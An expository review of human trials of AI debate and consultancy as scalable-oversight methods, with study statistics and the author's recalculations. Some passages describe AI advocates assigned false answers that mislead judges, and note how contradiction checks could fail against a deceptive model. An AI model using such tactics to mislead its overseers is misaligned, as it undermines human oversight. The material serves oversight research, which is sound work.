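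They also told half of the judges about a £6 bonus, which a judge would earn if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect, and nobody earned it. One judge's method came close, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Since the bonus did not depend on the judge's own answers, the study is weak evidence on whether paying judges for accuracy would help.

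### How judges handled the model's mistakes

Each of the 192 judges had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they were also right in about 82% of the 576 cases where the model had been right. So they corrected 72 mistakes but rejected about 103 correct answers. When judges disagreed with the model's original answer, they were right only about 41% of the time.

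In 20 of the 72 corrections, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, so the judge only had to believe it. In 40 others, the judge caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Judges who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but this result comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis and needs repeating. These judges were also slower to trust the model. The odds they gave its answer roughly tripled between their first and final judgments, compared with about a fivefold rise among judges who saw no arguments.

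Judges who saw no arguments had better Brier scores than those who did, probably because they were more confident in the model, which was right three times out of four.

### Why a gain on wrong answers can disappear

A method can help judges catch mistakes without raising their overall accuracy. The table gives a hypothetical example in which the model gets 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong. It shows how many the judges answer correctly in two conditions.

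| Condition | Model right (75 questions) | Model wrong (25 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge hears only the model's side | 66 (88%) | 5 (20%) | 71 |
| Judge hears both sides | 60 (80%) | 11 (44%) | 71 |

Judges catch more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes when they hear both sides, but they also doubt some of its correct answers. Correct answers are three times as common as wrong ones, so an 8-point loss in accuracy on the correct answers cancels a 24-point gain on the wrong ones.

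In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using explanations written by ChatGPT. Compared with seeing a single explanation, seeing one for "true" and one for "false" made people more accurate when the single explanation would have been wrong, and somewhat less accurate when it would have been right. People who saw both explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only retrieved passages. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off with language models as judges.

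Study 1 did not show the loss, as judges who read both arguments were about as accurate as the others when the model was right. The gain was small because even 16 extra points on a quarter of the questions add only 4 points overall, about the difference between the two groups. Each person answered only four questions, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of that size.

Help from an AI can also make people less accurate on items the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. On items that Sonnet alone got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On items that Sonnet got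 right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the help. Overall accuracy barely differed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), even though people caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors when they had the help.

Shi and colleagues did not treat these differences as proof of cause and effect. Still, when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not just following its first choice.

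### Study 2: checking the answer online

Study 1's judges had little time and no outside source, so Recchia and colleagues ran a longer study with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

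Half of the participants in this study received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and no participant saw arguments for both sides. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of two verbs.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = 0.19). A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%. Two of these ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others did very badly, so the group is too small to show whether people would be better off without the AI.

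Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the answer. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI," and concluded that the AI must be correct.

That reasoning can be sound. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer and searches for a source that supports it. The search finds one 90% of the time when the answer is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. Finding a source should raise the judge's confidence to about 79%, and finding none should lower it to 50%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence in them should fall to about 71%. In Study 2 it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to supporting evidence or too little to its absence.

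Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Their design cannot cleanly separate this from automation bias, because the belief people were confirming came from a machine. The result also comes from only twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the online evidence on some of them may have been misleading or hard to understand. Subject experts thought only 39% of the model's suggestions on those questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

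Paying for correct answers may have made some difference. In the first wave of 67 people, who received a flat fee, those given the suggestions did slightly worse than those without them (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The gap disappeared in the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer, but that wave had only 39 people and the researchers had also changed the instructions. Confidence in wrong answers still rose after research in both waves.

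People can improve on simply accepting the AI's verdicts if they judge only the cases where the AI is not confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that was 87.7% accurate on 1,918 sentences. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. Combined accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. This suggests that judges may do better when they see only the evidence than when they see the answer they are supposed to check.

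### How far this was a test of debate

Only Study 1 resembles a debate, and only in part. The 2026 version calls its two arguments a "one-turn debate," but GPT-3.5 wrote them separately and neither answered the other. The study therefore used double consultancy, followed by a conversation with the model, and did not test rebuttal. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study debates with several turns, and that their null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

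Recchia and colleagues also used a different comparison, open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to support instead of being assigned one, and so is usually right. They knew of no published trial with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy by a leading model. They recommend that future trials include it, because a judge who knows a trusted AI's answer may favour it before the debate begins.

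## Judges who begin with a wrong belief (2025 and 2026)

People can also favour an answer before a debate because of what they already believe about the subject. The story trials avoided this problem by asking about stories the judges had never read. But someone supervising an AI system that answers medical or scientific questions will often already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. Two research groups tested whether debate could correct wrong beliefs. They asked judges for their answer before and after the arguments.

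In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Carro and colleagues asked people about technologies few of them knew well. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not rise with consultancy. Carro's result is good evidence that people learned from the debates, but weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

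### COVID-19 and climate claims

For the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues first surveyed 650 US residents through Prolific. They classed respondents as sceptical if they thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. They then chose 68 respondents with clear and consistent answers, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics.

Some claims were politically charged, such as whether the drug hydroxychloroquine reliably helps hospital patients. Others were obscure, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Each judge received up to 15 claims related to the survey questions they had answered.

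At the start of a session, the judge marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as a lone consultant or as both debaters. Judges in the consultancy sessions had to write a response in each round. The judge then gave a final verdict and explained it.

The models could cite web pages. The researchers supplied both reliable sources and misinformation, so the side defending the wrong verdict also had real pages to cite. Judges could not open the sources. The models did not know what the judge believed.

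The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates. On COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These average about 10 points, the top of the reported range, so the 4-point advantage at the bottom probably comes from the climate claims.

Debate also improved calibration. Judges' average Brier score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy. After consultancy, judges scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, mainly because many of them had become very sure of wrong verdicts.

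### Why mainstream judges seemed to gain more

The mainstream judges gained more from debate than the sceptics because they had done worse in consultancy, where their odds of being right were 0.70 times those of the sceptics (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10). In debates the two groups were about equally accurate, with an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). The larger gain therefore does not show that debate mostly helps people who already hold accurate views.

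If both groups were right about 70% of the time after debates, the published gains imply that mainstream judges were right in about 55% of consultancies and sceptics in about 65%. The study does not explain why sceptics would do better with a lone consultant. The difference may be due to chance, since neither odds ratio differs significantly from 1. The test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was not significant either (p = 0.13).

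The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, each had already practised on six or seven claims. Both the selection and the practice could have made debate look better than it was.

Before seeing any arguments, judges had almost the same Brier scores in the debate sessions (0.272) as in the consultancy sessions (0.266), so the selected judges do not seem to have known more about COVID-19. They could still have been better at weighing arguments. Comparing the same 51 people in both conditions would have removed the effect of selection, and having half of them judge debates first would have controlled for practice.

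### Questions about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each person only one question. They also chose subjects on which people were likely to have weak beliefs, because strong beliefs tend to concern political disputes with no agreed answer. Their ten subjects included quantum computers, nuclear fusion and the printing of human organs.

For each subject, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, followed by ten pairs of narrower statements. One general pair was about whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound, and one of the narrower pairs was about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement in that narrower pair was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea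 was not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably find the false statement more believable.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each narrower pair for three rounds. They wrote at the same time, used at most 100 words per turn, and had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with the matching general statement, because a model trained to be truthful might otherwise have defended the false statement by giving it almost the same meaning as the true one.

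In the debate about US policy, the debater for the true statement pointed out that the US banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973 and that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The opponent argued that research had shown commercial supersonic flight was unworkable, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge with no other source of information had to decide which debater was making up the history.

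The researchers recruited about 690 English speakers through Prolific and told them not to look anything up. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Where one belief group was too large, they also removed some of its members at random. This left 507 judges in five experiments. (The group sizes in the paper's tables, or implied by its percentages, add up to only 493.)

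Two of the experiments tested ordinary debate and consultancy. The debate judges read a finished transcript, while the consultancy judges questioned Claude themselves. The table splits each group by whether the judge had chosen the true or false general statement.

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
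| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the gain was statistically significant for debate judges as a whole (p = 0.028) but not for either belief group separately.

These percentages mean that 19 of the 54 debate judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 judges who started wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who started right switched to the wrong one. Debate mostly changed the minds of judges who were wrong, while consultancy changed more minds overall but about equally in both directions. That pattern would be expected if judges tended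 to believe whatever the consultant argued.

### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues summarise the result as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not." The p-value of 0.028 comes from comparing the debate judges' answers with their own earlier answers, so it does not show that judges ended up more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

A before-and-after gain shows that people did better with the debate than unaided, but an advantage over consultancy would show that a supervisor should choose debate instead. Debate can produce a gain without having that advantage, particularly when the two groups start at different levels of accuracy. Here, the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the consultancy judges started slightly above it.

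The figures in the next table were calculated from the published group sizes and percentages. Carro and colleagues do not report these figures, and they are not corrected for multiple tests.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| After debate against before debate | 16.3 | 7 to 26 | 0.003 |
| After debate against guessing | 7.6 | −3 to 17 | 0.18 |
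| After debate against after consultancy | 8.9 | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
| Change with debate against change with consultancy | 18.8 | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |

Accuracy after debate (57.6%) was therefore not reliably different from 50% or from the 48.75% that judges reached after consultancy. A trial would need roughly 500 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.9 percentage points.

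The last row looks more favourable to debate, but 9.9 of its 18.8 points come from the gap between the groups at the start. The protocols cannot have caused that gap, because the judges had not read anything yet. It arose partly because 49% of the debate judges held the false general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges.

Comparing only final accuracy could be unfair to debate because its judges started with more mistaken beliefs. Comparing judges with the same general belief reduces this problem. Debate was ahead by 11.9 points among judges with the true belief and by 10.1 points among those with the false one. The combined advantage is about 11 points, but the interval (about −3 to 25) still includes zero.

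The groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers ran the conditions as separate experiments and adjusted pay during the study, so consultancy judges earned an average of £11.48 an hour and debate judges £16.93.

### The same step in two more experiments

In two of the other experiments, judges also read a debate and answered alone before discussing the question with anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one experiment and 3.8 in the other, and neither gain was significant. The 16.3-point gain was therefore the largest in three tests of the same effect.

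The three experiments together had 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (again calculated from the published percentages). With so many judges, the final accuracy is clearly better than guessing (p = 0.002), which the main experiment could not show on its own. The advantage over consultancy is 9.9 percentage points but remains uncertain (p = 0.11), mainly because only 80 people judged consultancies.

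These results matter because the judges learned from arguments whose facts they could not check, without any verified quotations. But their accuracy was only 58.6%, compared with 84% to 88% in the successful story trials.

### Applying a corrected belief to a new question

In another experiment, 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. After the debate about US policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced the judge that supersonic airliners existed, the judge could work out the answer to the second question.

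Judges' accuracy was 58.4% on the new question and 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Because the two questions differed, Carro and colleagues could not treat this as an ordinary before-and-after gain. They instead compared the 58.4% with guessing and found that it was not significantly better (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

Accuracy was almost the same as when the final question matched the debate (57.6%), which suggests that the benefit of debate carried over. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two experiments runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so the benefit could have carried over completely or mostly been lost.

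The test was also fairly easy to pass. The debaters had to keep defending their general statements, so each debate was partly about whether the technology existed, and a judge who settled that could answer many related questions. The result is useful if a supervisor's mistakes all stem from a single false belief, but it does not show that reading a debate makes people better judges of unrelated questions.

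### Confidence

Judges became more confident in both conditions, especially with consultancy, which did not improve their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 with consultancy and from 58.2 to 67.9 with debate. Judges in the COVID-19 study had also become overconfident after hearing from a single adviser.

These confidence ratings are not probabilities. Zero meant "not at all confident," so a judge who was guessing might have chosen 0, 20 or 50. The ratings can show whether more confident judges were right more often, but not whether judges who chose 70 were right 70% of the time.

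Confident judges were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from the debate and discussion experiments, where overall accuracy was 61.3%. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy was 74.0%. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments, so a supervisor using it would discard most verdicts and still be wrong on a quarter of those kept. Confident verdicts in the 2024 story debates were 94% accurate.

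People who were less confident before the debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than people who were more confident, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its direction is consistent with weak beliefs being easier to correct.

### Discussion among judges

Several people judging together might catch mistakes that one person would miss. In the first of the two discussion experiments, two to four people who had read a debate chatted online for 3 to 10 minutes. One of the researchers joined as a neutral coordinator and posted prepared prompts to encourage everyone to take part. Each person then answered again.

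In the second experiment, one person joined a chat with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave each model an invented personality and one of the two statements to argue for. The human participants did not know whom or what they were talking to. Because the models argued for opposite answers, the chat resembled a second, shorter debate.

| Discussion with | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
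|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Neither kind of discussion made a significant difference to accuracy. When people talked to each other, few changed their answers. Based on the percentages, 6 of the 127 participants switched from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. As in consultancy, people became more confident, by about 5 points on average, without becoming more accurate.

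The discussions may have been too short to help. The participants may also have had little new information to give each other, because they had just read the same debate and could not look anything up.

### Voting and confidence-weighted voting

Voting gave the highest accuracy of any method in the study. To test it, Carro and colleagues reused judgments from the three experiments in which people had answered alone after a debate on the same question. They sorted 216 of those people into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having seen the same debate.

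They counted the votes in two ways. In ordinary voting, the answer with two or three votes won. In confidence-weighted voting, each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. For example, if two judges chose A with confidence ratings of 30 and 40, and the third chose B with 90, A would win the ordinary vote and B would win the weighted one.

The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with ordinary voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting (p = 0.028 for both increases). After the debate, weighted voting produced the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups and ordinary voting in 45, a difference too small to show that weighting works better.

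Both methods gained 19.4 points, more than any experiment with single judges, but much of that comes from the arithmetic of voting. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when p is below 50% and more accurate when p is above 50%. In the three experiments combined, individual accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Under the formula, majority accuracy would rise from about 48% to about 63%, a gain of 15 points instead of 10, even though no judge learned any more from the debate.

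Final accuracy is therefore a fairer measure of what voting adds. Groups reached 62.5%, which is close to the formula's 63% and only about 4 points above single judges. Voting adds more when individual judges are already accurate. Three independent judges who were each right 88% of the time, as in the 2024 story debates, would have a correct majority about 96% of the time.

The formula also assumes that judges make different mistakes. If a misleading debate fools everyone who reads it, three votes are no better than one. Everyone in a group here had read the same debate, unlike the judges in the 2024 pooling results. However, 72 groups are too few to distinguish the groups' 62.5% accuracy from the 59% that single judges achieved. The researchers also formed no voting groups from the consultancy judges, so the study cannot show whether voting helps more with debate than with consultancy.

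### What kinds of belief debate corrected

The two studies seem to disagree about who benefits most, but these results use different baselines. On COVID-19, mainstream judges gained more from debate relative to consultancy. In the technology study, people with a false general belief improved more relative to their own earlier answers (24.4 points, compared with 8.5 for the others). Relative to consultancy, the two belief groups in the technology study benefited about equally (10.1 and 11.9 points).

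People who began with a false general belief also had more room to improve, since only 20% of them had the right answer before the debate. Debate corrected some of their mistakes, but afterwards their average accuracy was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. It never rose above 48% in any of the experiments on technology.

The judges' beliefs were also fairly weak. Their general belief matched their answer to the narrower question only about 67% of the time, and their average confidence before the debate was below 60. Someone who has never thought about exascale computers has little reason to defend a guess about them. The COVID-19 study is a better test of firm beliefs, because its participants had lived through the pandemic and many had strong views on vaccines. However, the claims they judged were sometimes only loosely connected to those views. For example, a vaccine sceptic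 may have no opinion on how long droplets stay in the air.

Rahman and colleagues caution that their participants were English speakers in the United States and did not represent the country's population. They also studied only claims clearly true or false, and left open whether the results would hold for other subjects or outside a controlled experiment.

Carro and colleagues describe their questions as simple in structure. The difficulty came from unfamiliar facts, whereas supervising advanced AI may require people to follow many steps of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, but no subject experts checked them. They also did not vary the capability gap between debaters and judges, so they regard any explanation based on that gap as tentative.

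They also point out that their debaters defended statements chosen in advance, so the results show how debate performs on average, not in the worst case. A debater trained to win might look for the false claim that people are most inclined to believe, but debaters could not choose their claims in either study.

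## Which design differences could explain the split results

The trials differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why some found a benefit and others did not.

| Trial | Debaters | Judges | Turns per side | What judges could consult | Compared with | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, physics, 2019–2020 | People | Able people new to physics | Many | The debaters | Nothing | Not reliably |
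| Parrish and colleagues, one turn, 2022 | Paid writers | 194 crowd workers | 1 | The story, for 90 seconds | Quotations alone | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, 2022 | Paid writers | 16 selected freelancers | 2 | The story, for about 5 minutes | Quotations alone | No |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Skilled people | The debaters, taking turns | 2.7 on average | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | Yes |
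| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | The same people | 3.8 on average | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | No |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 trained annotators | 3 | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy; question alone | Yes |
| NYU coding pilots, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | 5 non-programmers | Interactive | The code and the web | Consultancy | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1, 2025 | An OpenAI model | 192 online participants | 1 | The model, by questioning it | Questioning the model only | Not overall |
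| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | An AI fact-checker | About 70 online raters per condition | 1 | The web | No help; evidence alone | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 51 selected online participants | 3 | Citations they could not open | Consultancy; own first answers | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 online participants | 3 | Nothing | Own first answers; consultancy | Yes over first answers, uncertain over consultancy |

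The debate in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues was one of ten conditions. It covered the 280 sentences for which their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. For each sentence, raters saw two reports from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Each report contained search results, quoted evidence, reasoning and a verdict, but neither included a rebuttal of the other.

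Raters who saw both reports in the debate were no more accurate than unaided raters, who scored 69.3%. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence scored 73.3%, significantly better than either the unaided raters (p = 0.023) or those who saw the debate (p = 0.003). The debate neither misled raters when the AI was wrong nor helped them when the AI was right, so they may have ignored it. The debate was twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

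### Turns and questions

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their debates might have helped when the 2022 ones had not. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters always had to expect another challenge. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not open the story, whereas the 2022 judges might have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

An open-ended debate could make debaters more careful, because a debater who expects a reply has reason to avoid claims that the opponent can disprove. The two-turn trial reused opening arguments from the one-turn trial, written by debaters who did not expect a reply, and nobody could answer the counter-arguments. It could therefore show whether a reply informs the judge, but not whether expecting one makes debaters more careful.

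Still, debate can help judges when the number of rounds is fixed. Khan et al., Rahman et al. and Carro et al. all used three rounds, and judges benefited even though nobody could answer a false claim made in the final round.

None of these trials varied the number of rounds for human judges. Khan and colleagues tested model judges with one to six rounds. In debate, the judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. In consultancy, extra rounds made judges more accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. If people respond the same way, longer sessions would shrink debate's lead over consultancy.

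In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also found that the number of turns made no significant difference when a model judged school mathematics. They point out that the 2018 theory predicts a benefit from extra turns only on harder problems. Many story questions may be too simple to need extra turns, since one or two well-chosen lines can settle the answer.

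Whether judges could question the debaters explains even less of the split. In the 2024 story trial, judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who only read the transcript. Judges in the technology study improved even though they also only read.

### Access to other sources

Debate helped people only in trials where they had no other good way to find the answer. The 2022 judges could skim the story, the fact-checking raters could search the web, and the coding judges could read the code and search the web. None of these groups gained from debate. But hiding the source was not enough to make debate work. The 2023 judges could not read the story, and they still gained nothing from GPT-4's debates.

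Judges who have a second source can rely on it instead of the debate. The second source also makes the comparison group more accurate, which leaves less room for improvement, although the 2022 judges were still much less accurate than people who had read the whole story.

Results with model judges fit this pattern. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters had a text that the judges lacked, judges did better with debate than without help, but no better than judges who could read the text. Debate may therefore add little for a supervisor who can check the source directly.

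However, this explanation is hard to separate from others. Apart from the coding pilots, the trials that gave judges another source also had only one or two turns, and none used ordinary consultancy as the comparison. In the coding pilots, the models defended wrong answers so badly that the judges had little need for an opponent.

### Debaters, judges and pay

The best evidence that debaters' skill matters is a comparison within the 2023 trial. People and GPT-4 debated the same type of question, under the same rules and before the same judges, but only debates between people beat consultancy. The GPT-4 sessions began months later, though, so skill may not be the only difference between the two groups.

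Debaters' skill is a less certain explanation for the 2022 results. The writers were freelancers, not trained debaters, but readers who knew the stories rated their arguments as competent. Nobody has rated the 2022 and 2023 arguments on the same scale.

The 2022 writers also earned larger bonuses for defending wrong answers, while at NYU in 2023 the same scoring rule applied to both sides. But the larger bonus does not seem to have produced better arguments for wrong answers, since readers rated the honest arguments slightly higher.

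Careless judging cannot explain both null results from 2022. The one-turn trial used crowd workers who earned more by working faster, but the two-turn trial got the same result with 16 people who had done best in a pilot. Carro and colleagues found a gain with ordinary online participants, so debate does not require specially trained judges.

Judges' experience can still change a result. As the fact-checking raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. The NYU judges of 2023 had even more support, since they learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. By the time these meetings became regular, the judges already knew how to judge human debates, so they mostly discussed consultancies and GPT-4. One tip was to ask a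 consultant for passages from the beginning and end of the story. This coaching probably made it harder for debate to outperform consultancy.

Both successful story trials paid judges by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush. But the researchers also changed the comparison condition and the judges' access to the story, so the effect of pay is unknown.

### Quotations alone or one unreliable adviser

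The 2022 trials tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the debaters' quotations. Most later trials tested whether two opposed advocates are better than one unreliable advocate. Debate could be better than a single unreliable advocate even if arguments don't help a judge who already has the quotations.

If judges learn almost everything from the quotations, they would lose little without the arguments. With only one advocate, they would lose the other's quotations, which half the time would be the ones supporting the correct answer. Debate would therefore beat consultancy even if the advocates' reasoning didn't help.

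No trial in which debate helped had a condition where people saw only the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested that condition with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the model did better without the arguments. By the end of a human debate in 2023, the judge had seen about 970 characters of a 27,700-character story. Nobody knows how often judges would have picked the correct answer from those characters alone.

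In human trials that compared arguments with evidence, arguments have not helped judges more. This was the result in both 2022 trials and in the fact-checking study. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* also found that explanations for and against a claim were not significantly better than retrieved passages. But all four studies used short formats with at most one reply, and the fact-checking raters who saw only evidence had much less to read than those who saw the debate.

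Arguments alone can help judges. The judges in the technology study saw no verified quotations and had no text to search, yet their answers improved.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that consultancy is a weak baseline. In their view, if debate beats it, that only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They object to the naive baseline for a similar reason, because a judge who sees only the question has less information than one who reads a debate.

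Two human trials show that judges' accuracy can depend heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. The table gives their accuracy by whether the consultant defended the right or wrong answer. The 2025 split is the sum of subgroups that Rahman and colleagues published, and the 88% is implied by the overall 2023 result.

| Trial | Consultant defends correct answer | Consultant defends wrong answer | All consultancies | Debate |
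|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, human experts, 2023 | 88% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o, 2025 | 84% | 37% | 60% | 70% |

In both trials, judges did better with an honest consultant than with a debate. Debate produced better results overall because it prevented so many of the errors that dishonest consultants caused.

Consultancy would overtake debate if consultants defended the correct answer often enough. If judges responded to each kind of consultant as they did in these trials, consultancy would match debate on the story questions when consultants defended the correct answer about 86% of the time (0.86 × 88 + 0.14 × 60 ≈ 84). On the COVID-19 claims, the figure would be about 70%. Judges who knew that their consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which could change both figures.

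Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a method rewards an AI for telling the truth, instead of how often the judge is right. They call their measure the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p₁) − log(p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after hearing an AI argue for that one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, then ln p₁ − ln p₀ is about 0.29. A positive difference means the AI would score higher by being honest.

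Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 100 school mathematics questions, with the small model GPT-4o mini as judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

Measuring the reward for honesty as the gap between honest and dishonest win rates leaves the human results unchanged. In the 2023 consultancies, honest consultants won over the judge 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a gap of 48 percentage points. In debate, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, a gap of 68 points. When half the consultants are dishonest, the gap equals twice the judge's percentage accuracy minus 100, so the method with the higher accuracy also has the larger gap. Using logarithms weights the probabilities differently and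 can change which method has the larger reward for honesty.

### The case for consultancy

Michael and colleagues justify consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. Current models may rarely argue for false answers deliberately, so the researchers assign the wrong answer to produce the behaviour they want to study. They accept that a real model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time.

Assigning the consultant the wrong answer in half the sessions also makes the comparison with debate fairer, because a judge who knows only the rules should start at 50% in both conditions. If the consultant were usually right, judges could score well by deferring, and the trial would be a poor test of whether they can detect a lie.

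In two trials, judges were also more accurate after a debate than before it, so debate's advantage over consultancy was not just an effect of bad consultants. On COVID-19 claims, accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, while in consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The technology study had a similar pattern. However, the judges gave their first answers before seeing any evidence, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from the arguments.

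### Double and open consultancy

In double consultancy, judges hear both sides, but the two sides don't reply to each other. Comparing it with consultancy and debate would show how much of debate's lead over consultancy comes from hearing both sides and how much from rebuttal. For example, if judges were right 74% of the time in consultancy, 81% in double consultancy and 84% in debate, hearing both sides would account for seven percentage points of the lead and rebuttal for three.

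Arnesen and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2024 in a study that trained language models to debate. Recchia and colleagues reported that it was the strongest baseline they tried. No trial in the table used human judges to compare it with a longer debate. Three trials did use something close to it under the name of debate, and none found an overall benefit: the one-turn trial of 2022, Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, and the fact-checking study.

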